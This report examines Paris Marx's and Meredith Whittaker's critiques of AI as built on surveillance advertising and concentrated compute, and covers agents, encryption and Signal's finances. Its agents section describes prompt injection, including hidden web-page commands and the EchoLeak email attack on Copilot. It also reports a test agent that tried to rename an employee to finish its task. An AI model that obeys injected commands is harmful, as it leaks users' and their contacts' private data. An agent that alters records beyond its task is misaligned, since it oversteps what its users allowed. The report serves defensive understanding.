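# Paris Marx's conversations with Meredith Whittaker on AI, surveillance and big tech

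## The podcast, the two speakers and their interviews

Paris Marx is a Canadian technology critic who hosts *Tech Won't Save Us*, a weekly interview podcast about the technology industry. Meredith Whittaker is president of the Signal Foundation, the non-profit behind the messaging app Signal. She also co-founded the AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the social effects of artificial intelligence (AI). Both argue that today's AI grew out of companies that earn money by collecting data on people, and that AI extends this collection. They also object to letting the same companies define what makes AI safe. Many AI developers instead see the gravest risk as a future system that escapes human control.

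It is hard to establish whether or when Whittaker appeared on Marx's podcast. Podcast directories reproduce the show's notes, with a date and length for each episode. MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us* covers 28 December 2023 to 7 October 2024, and a listing of Marx's *Tech Won't Save Us* (2024) extends to 29 November 2024. Another listing of Marx's *Tech Won't Save Us* covers 19 June 2025 to 28 May 2026, and Moon FM covers 20 August to 29 October 2026. None of these lists includes an episode with Whittaker as a guest. However, they omit the show's first three and a half years, December 2024 to mid-June 2025, part of the summer of 2026 and everything after October 2026, so an interview from one of those periods could exist. No transcript of a conversation between the two was found either, so this report has to rely on Whittaker's essays, talks and interviews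 with other people, and on Marx's books, articles and programmes.

### Marx and the podcast

Marx's first book, *Road to Nowhere* (2022), is about Silicon Valley's plans for transport. According to New Books Network's *Paris Marx, "Road to Nowhere"*, the book argues that many of the worst features of a society built around the car follow from specific policy decisions, often made in the interest of capital, and it singles out Elon Musk and Uber for criticism. His work on AI is similar in that it tends to start with who owns the infrastructure and who approved it. According to The Nation's author page, *Paris Marx*, he also writes a newsletter called Disconnect and is the author of *Hyperscale*, a book on data centres published in October 2026.

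MyPodcastData dates the podcast's hundredth episode to 3 February 2022. At one episode a week, the podcast would have started around the spring of 2020. Its standing description opens with the question "Silicon Valley wants to shape our future, but why should we let it?" The premise is that people who treat technology as separate from politics miss its consequences, especially for the most vulnerable. The Nation's *Tech Won't Save Us* describes the aim more bluntly, as explaining what new technologies and the companies behind them are doing to the world "and why we should stop them".

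The show's partner is The Nation, a left-wing American magazine. The partnership seems to date from January 2024, since the magazine appears in the episode notes for 11 January but not in those for 4 January, and the podcast entries on The Nation's page for Marx also go back to 11 January. Listeners provide much of the rest of the funding. On the page for the Tech Won't Save Us episode *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology*, Marx tells them that the show relies on their support because venture capitalists do not fund critical analysis of the industry. The show also carried advertising from late 2025. Its sponsors in 2026 included Incogni, which offers to get customers' personal data back, and Proton, which sells encrypted email, both of which depend on people wanting protection from the data collection that Marx criticises.

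An episode normally has one guest and lasts about an hour. Marx opens by naming the guest and their work, as in *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology w/ Gita Jackson* (Tech Won't Save Us, March 2026), and then asks questions. The episode notes include a short biography and links to articles that came up. In 2024 they also credited a transcriber. The guests listed in the directory are journalists, academics, campaigners and former tech workers, and none of them speaks for a large technology company. This gives guests room to develop an argument at length, but informed opponents seldom challenge it on the show.

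In several episodes, Marx discusses themes close to Whittaker's with other guests. On 18 January 2024 he spoke for an hour with Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, about a year of AI hype and, according to The Nation's *AI Hype Distracted Us From Real Problems* (2024), how AI companies had shaped regulation. In June 2025 he interviewed the journalist Karen Hao about OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and its pursuit of ever larger systems. In his notes, Marx connects that pursuit with worse data privacy and the survival of "surveillance capitalism". On 26 June the reporter Nitasha Tiku discussed chatbots that companies design to hold users' attention, and compared them with social media. That October, Chris Gilliard, who is writing a book on what he calls luxury surveillance, talked about glasses with built-in AI. Other episodes are about longtermism, the view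 that the far future should weigh heavily in present choices.

### Whittaker's career

Whittaker studied rhetoric and English literature at Berkeley and joined Google, one of the companies she now criticises, in 2006. She started in customer support and stayed for more than a decade. She later founded Google's Open Research group, which worked with academics and open-source programmers, and co-founded Measurement Lab (M-Lab), a worldwide network of servers that people can use to measure their internet connections. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Meredith Whittaker*, M-Lab now provides the largest source of open data on internet performance in the world. The project bears on her later argument because it needed hardware in many places to produce data on a global scale.

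In 2018 Whittaker wrote a petition against Project Maven, a contract under which Google was to develop image recognition for the US military's drone programme. More than three thousand Google employees signed it. Google did not renew the contract. On 1 November she and six other organisers published the demands of the Google walkout, in which over 20,000 employees around the world left their desks. The immediate cause was a reported $90 million payout to Andy Rubin, a vice president whom a colleague had accused of sexual misconduct, but anger over the company's military and surveillance work also contributed. Whittaker later said that Google retaliated against her.

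July 2019 is the better-supported date for Whittaker's departure from Google, though some biographies give 2018, the year of the walkout. TechStuff's *The Story*, a podcast interview with her, gives thirteen years at the company and a resignation in 2019. In The Markup's *Back into the Trenches of the Crypto Wars* (2023), she says she started in 2006 and stayed for over thirteen years, which fits July 2019 and rules out 2018.

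While still at Google, Whittaker founded AI Now in 2017 with Kate Crawford, a scholar of the social effects of AI, after a White House symposium. She first put her views to legislators through this work. In June 2019 she told a committee of the House of Representatives that AI systems can entrench bias, and asked for legal protection for tech workers who blow the whistle. In January 2020 she testified to another House committee on facial recognition. She argued that even an accurate system lets powerful institutions watch people with little power, so bias was not the core problem. She also warned that a technical audit could be used to justify a system without changing that imbalance. She later made a similar objection to the safety tests that AI companies run on their own products.

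Whittaker published two essays in 2021. In one, listed on The Nation's page *Meredith Whittaker*, she and Nantina Vgontzas urged the left to contest control over algorithms, data and infrastructure. The other, *The Steep Cost of Capture*, is about how university researchers depend on technology companies. In November 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency that enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed that she had joined as senior adviser on AI to its chair, Lina Khan. She held that post until she became Signal's president in September 2022. Signal uses end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, so the service cannot use the contents to target advertising.

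Her interviews with other people, from before and after that move, contain most of what she has said aloud about AI. The Dig's *Meredith Whittaker* lists two for that left-wing podcast: one with Astra Taylor in September 2020 on the political economy of big technology companies, and one in June 2023, together with Edward Ongweso Jr. and Sarah Myers West, on the "AI hype machine". *Signal president Meredith Whittaker is building an alternative to Big Tech* (Hinchliffe, 2022), a Fortune profile with the phrase "surveillance business model" in its headline, appeared on 29 November 2022, one day before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Whittaker's critique therefore predates the chatbot boom, and she later applied it to chatbots. Because the critique took shape around advertising companies, it may not fit a firm that sells subscriptions as closely.

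### Three terms

The surveillance business model is a way of earning money by collecting data on people's behaviour, chiefly to target advertising. A company offers a free search engine, map or social network. It records what each user looks for, where they go and what holds their attention, and uses these records to predict which advertisements they are likely to click. Advertisers pay to reach the users most likely to respond. Since more records can improve the predictions, the company has a reason to collect more than the service needs. Whittaker sometimes uses a wider definition. Speaking to the Indian news site The Wire, she counted training AI on user data as part of the model, alongside selling ads. A company that carries no advertising but trains AI on its customers' conversations is in the surveillance business only under this wider definition, so it matters which definition a critic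 or defender is using.

Compute means the chips, servers and electricity used to train and run AI models. To train a model, engineers feed it a very large number of examples while a program adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, until its predictions improve. To run it, a company computes a new answer for each request. Companies train and run the largest models in data centres, which are buildings full of servers, and few can afford to build many. In the notes to *Data Vampires*, a four-part series from October 2024, Marx names Amazon, Microsoft and Google as the dominant companies in the cloud market, where other firms rent computing power. *Meredith Whittaker*, a biography from the American privacy organisation EPIC, credits her research with helping people see how far modern AI requires this concentration of resources.

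Industry-led AI safety covers research, voluntary commitments and policy proposals that AI companies produce or fund. Examples include a laboratory testing whether its own model would help someone build a weapon, a university running the same test with the laboratory's money, and a draft law that the laboratory's executives put to legislators. Some of this work concerns existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. But many people who worry about extinction have no tie to an AI company, and companies also do safety work on fraud or self-harm. Objecting to who pays for safety research is therefore different from objecting to worry about extinction, although the two objections often appear together in Whittaker's interviews.

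### The argument in three steps

In a conversation for the AI Now Institute's *What is AI?*, Whittaker ties the rise of AI to the privatisation of the internet and the growth of surveillance advertising. Companies had already gathered data through years of surveillance, and had the machines to process it, when AI methods arrived that could use both. She plays down the systems themselves, telling Slate that they are "basically statistical systems that make predictions based on large amounts of data", in a passage Belshaw quotes in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. Documents can confirm or refute this historical account. She has also made a stronger claim, that AI "requires the surveillance business model", in an interview that the forum Tildes excerpted as *Signal's Meredith Whittaker*. A single capable model built from other data, by a company with another source of income, would refute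 that claim without affecting the historical one.

In the same interview, Whittaker said that "AI is a surveillance technology" and called it an exacerbation of what had been going on since the late 1990s. Part of the idea is that firms want more data to improve their models, which gives them a new reason to collect it. The other part is that a system that sorts faces, scores job applicants or summarises someone's messages produces new information about people, which an employer or a police force can act on. The claim needs support from the systems in use in 2026. Evidence about the 2000s cannot settle it, because plenty of technologies have outgrown the purposes of those who first paid for them.

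In the third step, Whittaker and Marx argue that the companies that profit from AI should not be the ones to judge its dangers. According to Belshaw's summary of the Slate interview, Whittaker contrasts the harm that marginalised people suffer now with a possible future harm to the very powerful, and thinks the second gets disproportionate attention. The same complaint appears in the title of Marx's episode with Gebru, "AI Hype Distracted Us From Real Problems". The argument contains two claims. The first is that companies have an interest in which dangers the public and legislators discuss, which is plausible on its face and can be checked against their lobbying and spending. The second is that the dangers they prefer to discuss are remote or imaginary. A conflict of interest cannot establish that, because a company that stands to gain from a warning may still be right about the danger.

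## How the argument traces AI to advertising data and concentrated computing power

### From the commercial internet to the server fleet

Whittaker's history of AI begins in 1997, when the Clinton administration published *The Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, its rules for business on the internet. In *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s*, a keynote to security researchers, Whittaker (2024) draws on the scholar Matthew Crain to show that the framework endorsed advertising as the source of revenue for online services and put no restrictions on what private companies could collect about their users. She argues that the policy encouraged surveillance as well as permitting it, because companies that knew more about their users could target advertisements more closely.

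Whittaker does not think the outcome was inevitable. Subscriptions and publicly funded networks were under discussion in the 1990s, and government advisers warned about privacy. She partly blames privacy campaigners, who spent the decade fighting for the right to use strong encryption and won it in 1999, but treated the state as the only threat. Companies then encrypted card payments, which they needed for commerce, while large email providers left private messages readable. Whittaker slightly overstates the lack of rules for the internet, since Congress passed a law in 1998 on data about children under 13. But it had not passed a general privacy law when she gave the talk.

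Advertising paid for the data and computing power that AI later needed. Google and Facebook collected huge amounts of data on what people searched for and clicked on, and built fleets of servers to process it. According to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the fight to reclaim AI from Big Tech’s control*, advertising brought in over $140 billion for Google and $84 billion for Facebook in 2020.

In a conversation for Al Jazeera's *The AI series* (2024), Whittaker describes how companies found a second use for these resources. In 2012 researchers showed that techniques from the late 1980s could do new things with huge amounts of data and computing power. A handful of large companies had both, and saw that they could use them to train AI models as well as to sell access to audiences. Accepting a prize in Hamburg in 2024, she said that the AI craze was "not the result of novel scientific approaches",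 as quoted in the magazine HOLO. Much of her account depends on this point, because the companies with the most servers would have had less of an advantage if new ideas had driven the improvement.

### AlexNet

The best-known result of 2012 came from Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and their supervisor Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto. Their system, AlexNet, sorted photographs into a thousand categories. It was a convolutional neural network, which slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across an image. Each filter responds to a particular pattern. Early layers pick out edges and colours, and later layers combine these into more complex shapes. The network learns the filters from labelled pictures. Yann LeCun's group at AT&T Bell Laboratories had developed networks of this type from 1988, and cash machines used them to read cheques.

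AlexNet was much larger, with 60 million parameters. The team trained it for five to six days on two Nvidia graphics cards (GPUs) in Krizhevsky's bedroom, using about 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a database of labelled web images. In the ImageNet contest, a system could make five guesses for each picture and was marked wrong only if all five missed. The Toronto entry had an error rate of 15.3 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. The three wrote in their paper that they could improve the results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available".

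This supports Whittaker's claim about the technique, which was largely an old one with more data and computing behind it, but not her claim about where the resources came from. Fei-Fei Li, who created ImageNet, was an academic. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* recounts that the project strained her research budget and received little attention for its first couple of years. People labelled the pictures by hand, and Nvidia had developed its graphics chips for video games. The team did not need any company's records of user behaviour, and two students could run the equipment at home.

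*Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker, 2024) treats AlexNet as an efficiency gain, because a few graphics chips could compete with tens of thousands of ordinary processors. Developers used the saving to train bigger models for longer, though it might have opened AI research to more people. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, in which people may use more of a resource when it becomes more efficient to use. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, puts the growth in compute for the largest models at 300,000-fold from 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, the increase would take about five years.

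Universities had not yet fallen behind in 2014, when a Google team won the ImageNet contest but a group at Oxford also achieved leading results. Because AlexNet came from a university, the thesis holds mainly for the period after 2012, when companies with money and servers were best placed to exploit what a university had found. That is a weaker claim than Whittaker's statement that AI "grew out of this toxic model", made in the Hamburg speech reposted in *Meredith Whittaker, Winner of 2024 Helmut Schmidt Future Prize* (2024).

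Whittaker's dismissal of new scientific ideas also needs qualifying. Today's language models developed from the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. The design was a new idea, even though an advertising company paid for it. *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) attributes much of the progress since 2012 more to data science broadly than to neural networks in particular. ImageNet, a shared dataset with an open contest, fits that account quite well. *The steep cost of capture* (2025), an engineer's response to Whittaker that reuses the title of her 2021 essay, argues that language models are useful precisely because they keep improving with more computing and data, without theoretical breakthroughs. On that view, the willingness to spend on scale was itself a contribution.

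### Academic capture

*The Steep Cost of Capture* (Whittaker, 2021) describes a consequence for universities, academic capture, in which researchers depend on the companies they study for money, data or compute. If progress comes from scale, a researcher who wants to publish prominent work needs to run large experiments. Most universities cannot pay for these, so the researcher turns to a company for a grant or server time. This gives the researcher a reason not to offend the company, but legislators may still treat them as an independent expert.

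Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research* lists some of the ties she describes, including industry-sponsored doctorates, company offices on campus and a partnership between Amazon and the National Science Foundation, a US public funder, to define "fairness". In a passage of the essay that Antonio Casilli, a professor at Telecom Paris, sent to a mailing list, Whittaker adds that companies fund their weakest critics and promote rewards for finding bias in software, which she thinks reduce discrimination to a problem of bad code. A US commission under Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had recommended a public alternative, a national infrastructure for AI research, but she saw no plausible way to build one outside the existing industry.

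Whittaker draws a historical comparison with US military funding of science during the Cold War. In her account, the money steered universities towards military questions and made researchers complacent about exaggerated claims, while the military and its allies punished dissent. The Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a missile shield, shows how strongly such funding attracted researchers, but also that academics could organise against it in public. Its office for academic research began recruiting in 1985 and soon had about three thousand enquiries. When it called the response "immediate and overwhelming", opponents organised a pledge to refuse the money.

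*Strange Stability* (2026), a post about the Harvard historian Benjamin Wilson's book of the same name, complicates the comparison. Wilson describes experts at universities and think tanks who gained money and power partly by advocating arms control, so patronage seems to have reached people who warned about weapons as well as those who built them.

AI researchers may be worse off than Cold War physicists in one respect. A physicist who turned down missile-defence money could still work on other physics. According to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a research group without industrial-scale compute can study smaller models but may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about the most advanced ones. The effect of company money on academics' conclusions is much harder to judge. Google's break with Timnit Gebru in 2020, after she criticised its work on language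 models, is the best-known case of retaliation, but she was an employee, and a tenured professor with a company grant has more protection. Whittaker's argument about academics relies more on incentives than on measured bias.

Whittaker also traces the history of computing to the nineteenth century. Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical calculating engines, wrote an influential book on factory management, and Whittaker's essay *Origin Stories* treats the two as one project. Babbage meant his Difference Engine to replace the sixty to eighty clerks who had done the simplest sums for a set of French mathematical tables. Before such work could be automated, someone had to divide it into small, measurable tasks. Whittaker traces that method to plantations, where managers recorded the output of enslaved people and ranked them by it. Her evidence that Babbage wanted to control workers is strong.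 Her evidence for the link to slavery is less direct. It consists of similarities in record-keeping, plantation manuals that circulated among British capitalists, and an 1835 article about the slave trade that Babbage cited. She acknowledges that he may have repeated plantation methods without knowing it. The essay is also slightly at odds with her account of 1997, because if computing served to monitor workers from the start, stricter rules on advertising would have removed only one of the reasons to use it for surveillance.

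### What surveillance supplied

The claim that AI comes from surveillance could mean that surveillance supplied AI's training data, the money and machines to build it, or its customers. Whittaker often combines these three claims, but the evidence differs a good deal from one to the next.

The claim about data is weakest for language models. In the Slate interview that Belshaw quotes, Whittaker says that the companies' data was "gathered through surveillance, or some variant of the surveillance business model". That description fits systems that rank advertisements or recommend videos, which learn from records of what people click. But language models learn mostly from text. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes companies scraping it from the internet and hiring crowdworkers to write more. Whittaker herself told Al Jazeera that the text comes from places such as 4chan, Reddit,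 YouTube comments and Wikipedia. People wrote most of this for others to read, and Wikipedia carries no advertising. She could reply that advertising paid for YouTube and Reddit, which gave people somewhere to write, and that nobody asked the writers' permission. Both are good points, but copying public text without consent is a different wrong from tracking people's behaviour. The engineer's *The steep cost of capture* makes the related objection that OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral built leading models without decades of proprietary data.

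Revenue and computing power are a better basis for the thesis. Varoquaux and colleagues attribute 80 percent of Google's revenue and 90 percent of Meta's in 2022 to targeted advertising, and both companies used their income to build AI laboratories and data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic fit the thesis less easily because neither began as an advertising firm. In her conversation with the AI Now Institute, Whittaker says OpenAI had to partner with a company like Microsoft because it could not build its systems without that company's cloud. The institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* describes a similar dependence at Anthropic, which partnered with Amazon.

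This shows that the newcomers depended on large companies, but not that advertising paid for them. Microsoft earns most of its money from software and cloud services, and Amazon from shopping and cloud services. Google's investment in Anthropic is a more direct link. In her 2024 keynote, Whittaker includes all these companies by defining a technology company broadly, as one that either sells surveillance advertising or provides "services and infrastructure to those that do". Almost any cloud company fits that definition, which makes the claim very hard to disprove. A safer claim is that AI grew on concentrated computing power, and that advertising paid for a large part of that power.

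The claim about customers fits the 2010s best. Advertising and recommendation were among the first large commercial uses of the new networks, and Meta still invests heavily in AI for advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, built their businesses mainly on subscriptions and on fees from companies that use their models for work such as programming. If they later turned to advertising, that would support Whittaker's view of where the industry is heading.

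### Measured concentration and the dispute over open models

Studies of the industry support the claim of concentration more firmly than the claim about its origin. In a 2023 *Science* article, *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021. The share of new AI PhD graduates who went into industry rose from 21 percent in 2004 to about 70 percent in 2020. These figures end before ChatGPT's release, so they show how industry's lead arose but give little indication of its present size.

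In *Artificial Power* (2025), the AI Now Institute names the key players as Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, and concludes that the group has hardly changed in two years. But three of the six did not exist before 2015, so new companies can evidently reach the top, although OpenAI and Anthropic did so with backing from older ones. Varoquaux and colleagues cite estimates that three cloud companies provided two thirds of the $27 billion that young AI companies raised in 2023, and that AI start-ups paid most of their capital back to cloud providers. A cloud company can therefore profit from a rival's success both by investing in it and by selling it computing power.

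Entry has become more expensive since then. *capital and industry*, a page on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre campus completed in 2026 costs about $45 billion, including the chips, and takes one to two years to build. During that time, established companies can copy a newcomer's idea and run it on machines they already have. Large cloud companies have also issued bonds to pay for data centres. This borrowing somewhat weakens the link to advertising, but it favours companies that can borrow on that scale.

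The main evidence against Whittaker's thesis is open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Chinese companies have released many of these models, and some American businesses have adopted them. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in 2025 that his company used Qwen, a family of models from China's Alibaba. Such adoption matters to the thesis because a company can use a downloaded model without permission from Google or OpenAI. DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers, grew out of a hedge fund, so advertising was not the only business that could pay for a capable model.

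Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) had answered arguments of this kind a year before Chesky's remark, in *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. They accept that the most open systems let outsiders inspect, reuse and extend a model, but find that openness alone leaves power concentrated, because a developer still needs data, labour, software frameworks and compute, much of which large companies control. They also warn that companies can use talk of openness to strengthen their own position, as they did with earlier open-source software. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) cites research in which closed models had 80 percent of usage and 95 percent of revenue, although open ones cost about a sixth as much to deploy. Revenue understates the importance of open models, since a company running one on its own machines may pay the model's developer nothing.

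The reply is more convincing about training than about use. A business that runs a Chinese model on its own servers can keep using and modifying it even if the developer raises its prices or closes down. But training a successor of similar quality would take compute that few companies can afford, so the business will probably wait for one of them to release the next version.

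## How AI extends surveillance, and the alternatives the two propose

Whittaker's second claim is that AI extends surveillance by producing new data and new reasons to collect it. The claim is about uses such as scoring job applicants or searching employees' messages. A business running a Chinese model on its own servers can do these things as easily as Google could, so it makes little difference to an applicant who trained the model that ranks her.

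AI produces new data by classifying and predicting. A phone's location history lists places and times. From that list, a model trained on many others might label the phone's owner a night-shift worker or predict that she will soon move house. She supplied neither piece of information, and an insurer who buys the label can act on it even if it is wrong.

Recall, a Windows feature that Microsoft announced in May 2024, does something similar with a computer screen. It takes a screenshot every few seconds and stores the images in a searchable database, according to *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (jlund, 2025), a post on Signal's blog. Udbhav Tiwari, Signal's vice president of strategy, described the database in a December 2025 talk with Whittaker, transcribed in Learning Library's *Velvet Glove Coup*. One table holds text extracted from the screenshots, and another records the time spent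 in each app. A third, for topics such as medicine, money and travel, was still empty. Tiwari took this table as a sign that Microsoft meant to sort people's lives for targeting. The table is thin evidence of that, since topic labels would also help users search, but the same labels could serve both purposes.

AI agents give companies a clear incentive to seek access to more data. An agent carries out tasks by itself across a user's apps, files and accounts, and it generally works better the more of them it can read. Whittaker pointed to a Microsoft video in which executives said that access to emails, chats and files improved Copilot, the company's AI assistant. This incentive extends her critique to firms that sell subscriptions, which her argument about advertising fits poorly. But an agent can read a calendar without its maker keeping a copy or selling what it learned, and the use of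 such access for advertising is mostly a prediction.

### Mistakes and intended uses

Some of the harm comes from agents' mistakes. In the same talk, Whittaker described a Carnegie Mellon University test of agents on simulated office work. One agent could not find the colleague it had to message, so it tried to rename another employee to match. She also calculated that an agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will finish a 30-step task only 21 percent of the time (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). This assumes that every mistake makes the task fail and that the agent never corrects one. Agents have improved a great deal since then. *Signal is blocking screenshots* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Google's Gemini could order food and book rides through other companies' apps.

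A system can also do harm when it works as its makers intended. Tiwari gave the example of a user who asks Recall for the name of the Korean restaurant that Alice mentioned. Recall can find it only because the computer kept a readable copy of what Alice wrote, which she never agreed to. More accurate models would not protect her, and they may make her position worse, since people will give a reliable agent access to more of their accounts. Whittaker relied on the same distinction in her 2020 testimony on facial recognition.

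### An evening out

Whittaker has told versions of the same story about agents since March 2025. At the SXSW festival that month, her example was booking a concert, according to TechRadar's *Agentic AI has “profound” issues with security and privacy, Signal President says*. In Geneva that July, her example was a restaurant, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Delegated decisions, amplified risks* (2025). For example, someone might ask an agent to book dinner on Friday and tell three friends.

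The agent opens the calendar to find a free evening and sees the other appointments, including any with a doctor. It searches for a restaurant and fills in the booking form in a browser that may still be logged in to a bank. It needs a payment card, and it needs the contact list and the messaging app to invite the friends. It then has to read their replies to learn whether nine o'clock suits them. No ordinary app has access to all of this. Signal, for example, cannot open the calendar. Whittaker calls the separation between apps and the operating system a "blood-brain barrier", which agents break. She has compared agents' access to root permission, the right to do anything on a computer, though she told the Geneva audience that she meant this loosely.

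At SXSW, in remarks that beSpacific reproduces, Whittaker said that a model powerful enough for an agent would almost certainly run on a cloud server, and that the agent would probably read the user's data unencrypted. In December she added that agents usually combine several models, so one request may involve both the phone and a server. If a friend replies "nine is fine, I have chemo at four", that message can reach a company that could never have got it from Signal.

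End-to-end encryption cannot prevent this because it protects messages only as they travel between phones. Signal has to decrypt a message to show it, and the operating system can then read the text on the screen. Techlore's *How the FBI Read Signal Messages Without Breaking Signal* (2026) describes an example of this gap that did not involve AI. iPhones kept notification text in a database, from which the FBI recovered Signal messages that a suspect had deleted. Techlore later reported that Apple fixed the flaw in iOS 26.4.2. Apple could treat that access as a bug, but an AI agent reads messages because its user asked it to.

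The restaurant's website is a danger too, because a language model receives the user's request and the web page as text and cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions. An attacker can therefore hide a command in white letters on a white page, such as one to send the user's messages to another server. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Tiwari described EchoLeak, an attack on Copilot that needed only an email, which the victim did not have to open. When the victim asked Copilot to summarise unread mail, Copilot also read the command hidden in the email. Companies fix such flaws one by one, but Tiwari expects more of them for as long as models read data and commands in the same way.

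Constantin (2026) reports in *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'* that in June 2026 Whittaker called agents like Copilot a backdoor to private data. Users usually don't know about a backdoor, but the person who ordered dinner knows about the agent, at least roughly. The word fits the three friends better, because they wrote to one person on an encrypted app and may not know that an agent is reading too.

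### Safer designs for agents

Running the model on the user's device would keep the friends' replies away from a cloud company. Freedom of the Press Foundation, which supports journalists, suggested Apple's Siri AI as an alternative to giving ChatGPT access to one's messages. Siri AI runs on the device but sends harder requests to Private Cloud Compute, a service that prevents Apple from seeing them. But local processing leaves the data exposed to other software on the device, as it does with Microsoft's Recall. After the backlash in 2024, Microsoft made Recall opt-in and protected its database with a fingerprint or face check, but Tiwari said malware could still steal the contents once the user had logged in. jlund points out that a local model with the right permissions could also scan someone's files to build an advertising profile.

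Secure hardware offers similar protection on a server. A sealed part of the processor, called an enclave, decrypts the request, runs the model and encrypts the answer, so the server's owner cannot look inside. Signal co-founder Moxie Marlinspike now runs Confer, a chatbot whose conversations only the user can read, according to Constantin (2026), in *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*. This works well for a conversation, but an agent also has to act on what it reads, and Whittaker objects that it can still leak information from even the most secure enclave. A hidden command on the restaurant's page would work just as well on an agent running inside one.

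Narrow permissions limit what such a command can reach. Microsoft (2025) gives Windows agents an identity separate from the user's, so that each action can be traced to one or the other, and lets users choose whether to turn the feature on. The agents can open only certain personal folders, such as Documents, Downloads, Desktop and Pictures, but many people keep their tax returns and passport scans there. Whittaker objects that an agent confined to, say, email is much less useful than the general helper that companies advertise, and that an agent that keeps asking for permission becomes as annoying as a cookie banner.

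Whittaker is right about general-purpose agents, but arranging a dinner does not require one. An agent could look for tables using only the browser and a list of free evenings, then leave the user to pay. It could also send the invitation without seeing the replies. EFF, an American digital rights group, points out that sending messages raises different privacy concerns from receiving them. These limits would take the user a few extra minutes but remove most of the agent's sensitive access. According to Digital Watch's summary, Whittaker said in Geneva that her concerns were mainly about implementation, but by December she was calling the problems fundamental. Her Geneva position seems right for errands like this one, while her December position seems right for an agent that is supposed to handle anything.

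Signal has meanwhile started blocking agents itself. In May 2025 it kept its Windows app out of Recall's screenshots by setting the copy-protection flag that streaming services use to stop people recording films. On 20 November 2026, in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, Whittaker (2026) announced similar measures for phones and called the agents in operating systems "an existential threat to Signal". The app now blocks screenshots on iOS 27, and on Android when it detects an assistant trying to read the screen. In *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, Klosowski (2026) welcomed the change, which is on by default.

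This protection blocks users' own screenshots unless they turn it off, and on Windows it can stop screen readers for blind people from working. The Mac app has no such block, and an assistant on a friend's device may still read the conversation, according to *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026). In *AI Agent, AI Spy*, Tiwari and Whittaker therefore want operating systems to keep agents out of sensitive apps by default and to let users grant or refuse access app by app. Only Apple, Google and Microsoft can make these changes to their systems.

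### Signal's money and servers

Signal, a non-profit service that collects as little data as it can, is Whittaker's working alternative to the surveillance business model. In 2024 its foundation took in $29.4 million and spent $38.0 million, figures that Impala's *SIGNAL TECHNOLOGY FOUNDATION* confirms. The $8.6 million shortfall was more than twice the foundation's net assets at the end of 2023, which were $3.3 million according to ProPublica's *Signal Technology Foundation*, a collection of the foundation's tax filings. Signal almost broke even in 2023, on revenue of $35.8 million, but its only surplus from 2018 to 2024 was in 2019.

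Signal's independence depends on a few rich supporters. Brian Acton, a co-founder of WhatsApp, had lent the foundation $105 million by the end of 2018, interest-free and repayable in 2068. Acton made his fortune when Facebook bought WhatsApp, so advertising money indirectly helped pay for Signal. Contributions made up 64 percent of revenue in 2023. The largest grant of 2024 was over $11.2 million, according to Impala, or more than a third of that year's revenue. Signal also has to compete for engineers, and its 2023 filing lists a software developer paid about $440,000.

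Signal rents servers from the companies that Whittaker criticises. A major outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, took Signal down in October 2025. Elon Musk, whose foundation had given Signal $2 million in 2021 according to Grantable's *Signal Technology Foundation*, criticised its reliance on big technology companies. Whittaker replied that Signal had no real choice, because "the entire stack, practically speaking, is owned by 3-4 players", in a post quoted in Slashdot's *Signal Chief Explains Why the Encrypted Messenger Relies on AWS*. She also assured users that encryption stops Amazon from reading their messages, as The National (2025) reported. It does, but it cannot keep Signal running when Amazon's servers fail. Tech Policy Press called such outages "democratic failures" and urged societies to diversify their cloud services. A second provider would protect Signal against the next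 outage, but it would probably be another of the same three or four companies.

### Privacy law and organised workers

Signal protects only the people who use it. Tiwari and Whittaker consider law essential, though they warn that waiting for enforcement would take too long. Whittaker's case for a privacy law follows from her account of the 1990s. Judging by her own argument, a law that only required consent would do little about agents. In the December talk she compared accepting an agent to letting in plumbers who keep a copy of the keys and can admit anyone they want. People cannot meaningfully agree to actions that nobody can predict, and the friends in the dinner example are never asked. Limits on what an agent's maker may keep or reuse would protect them better. In Geneva she also suggested that governments set security standards for the software they buy, which would pressure companies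 even without a general privacy law.

Whittaker's case for organising workers rests largely on what happened at Google. The petition against Project Maven got results without any new law because employees knew about the contract and the company needed their labour. But this pressure works on only one employer at a time, and the Pentagon could take its work to another company. Organising is also risky for those who do it. Whittaker asked Congress for whistleblower protection, which shows that she expects workers to need the law as well.

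### Marx's case against scale

Marx puts more emphasis on who owns the infrastructure and how much of it there should be. In April 2025 Marx spoke on Radio New Zealand about "decoupling" from the American technology giants, and considered other models for schools, businesses and national security. This is an argument for digital sovereignty, a country's ability to run its essential digital services without relying on foreign companies.

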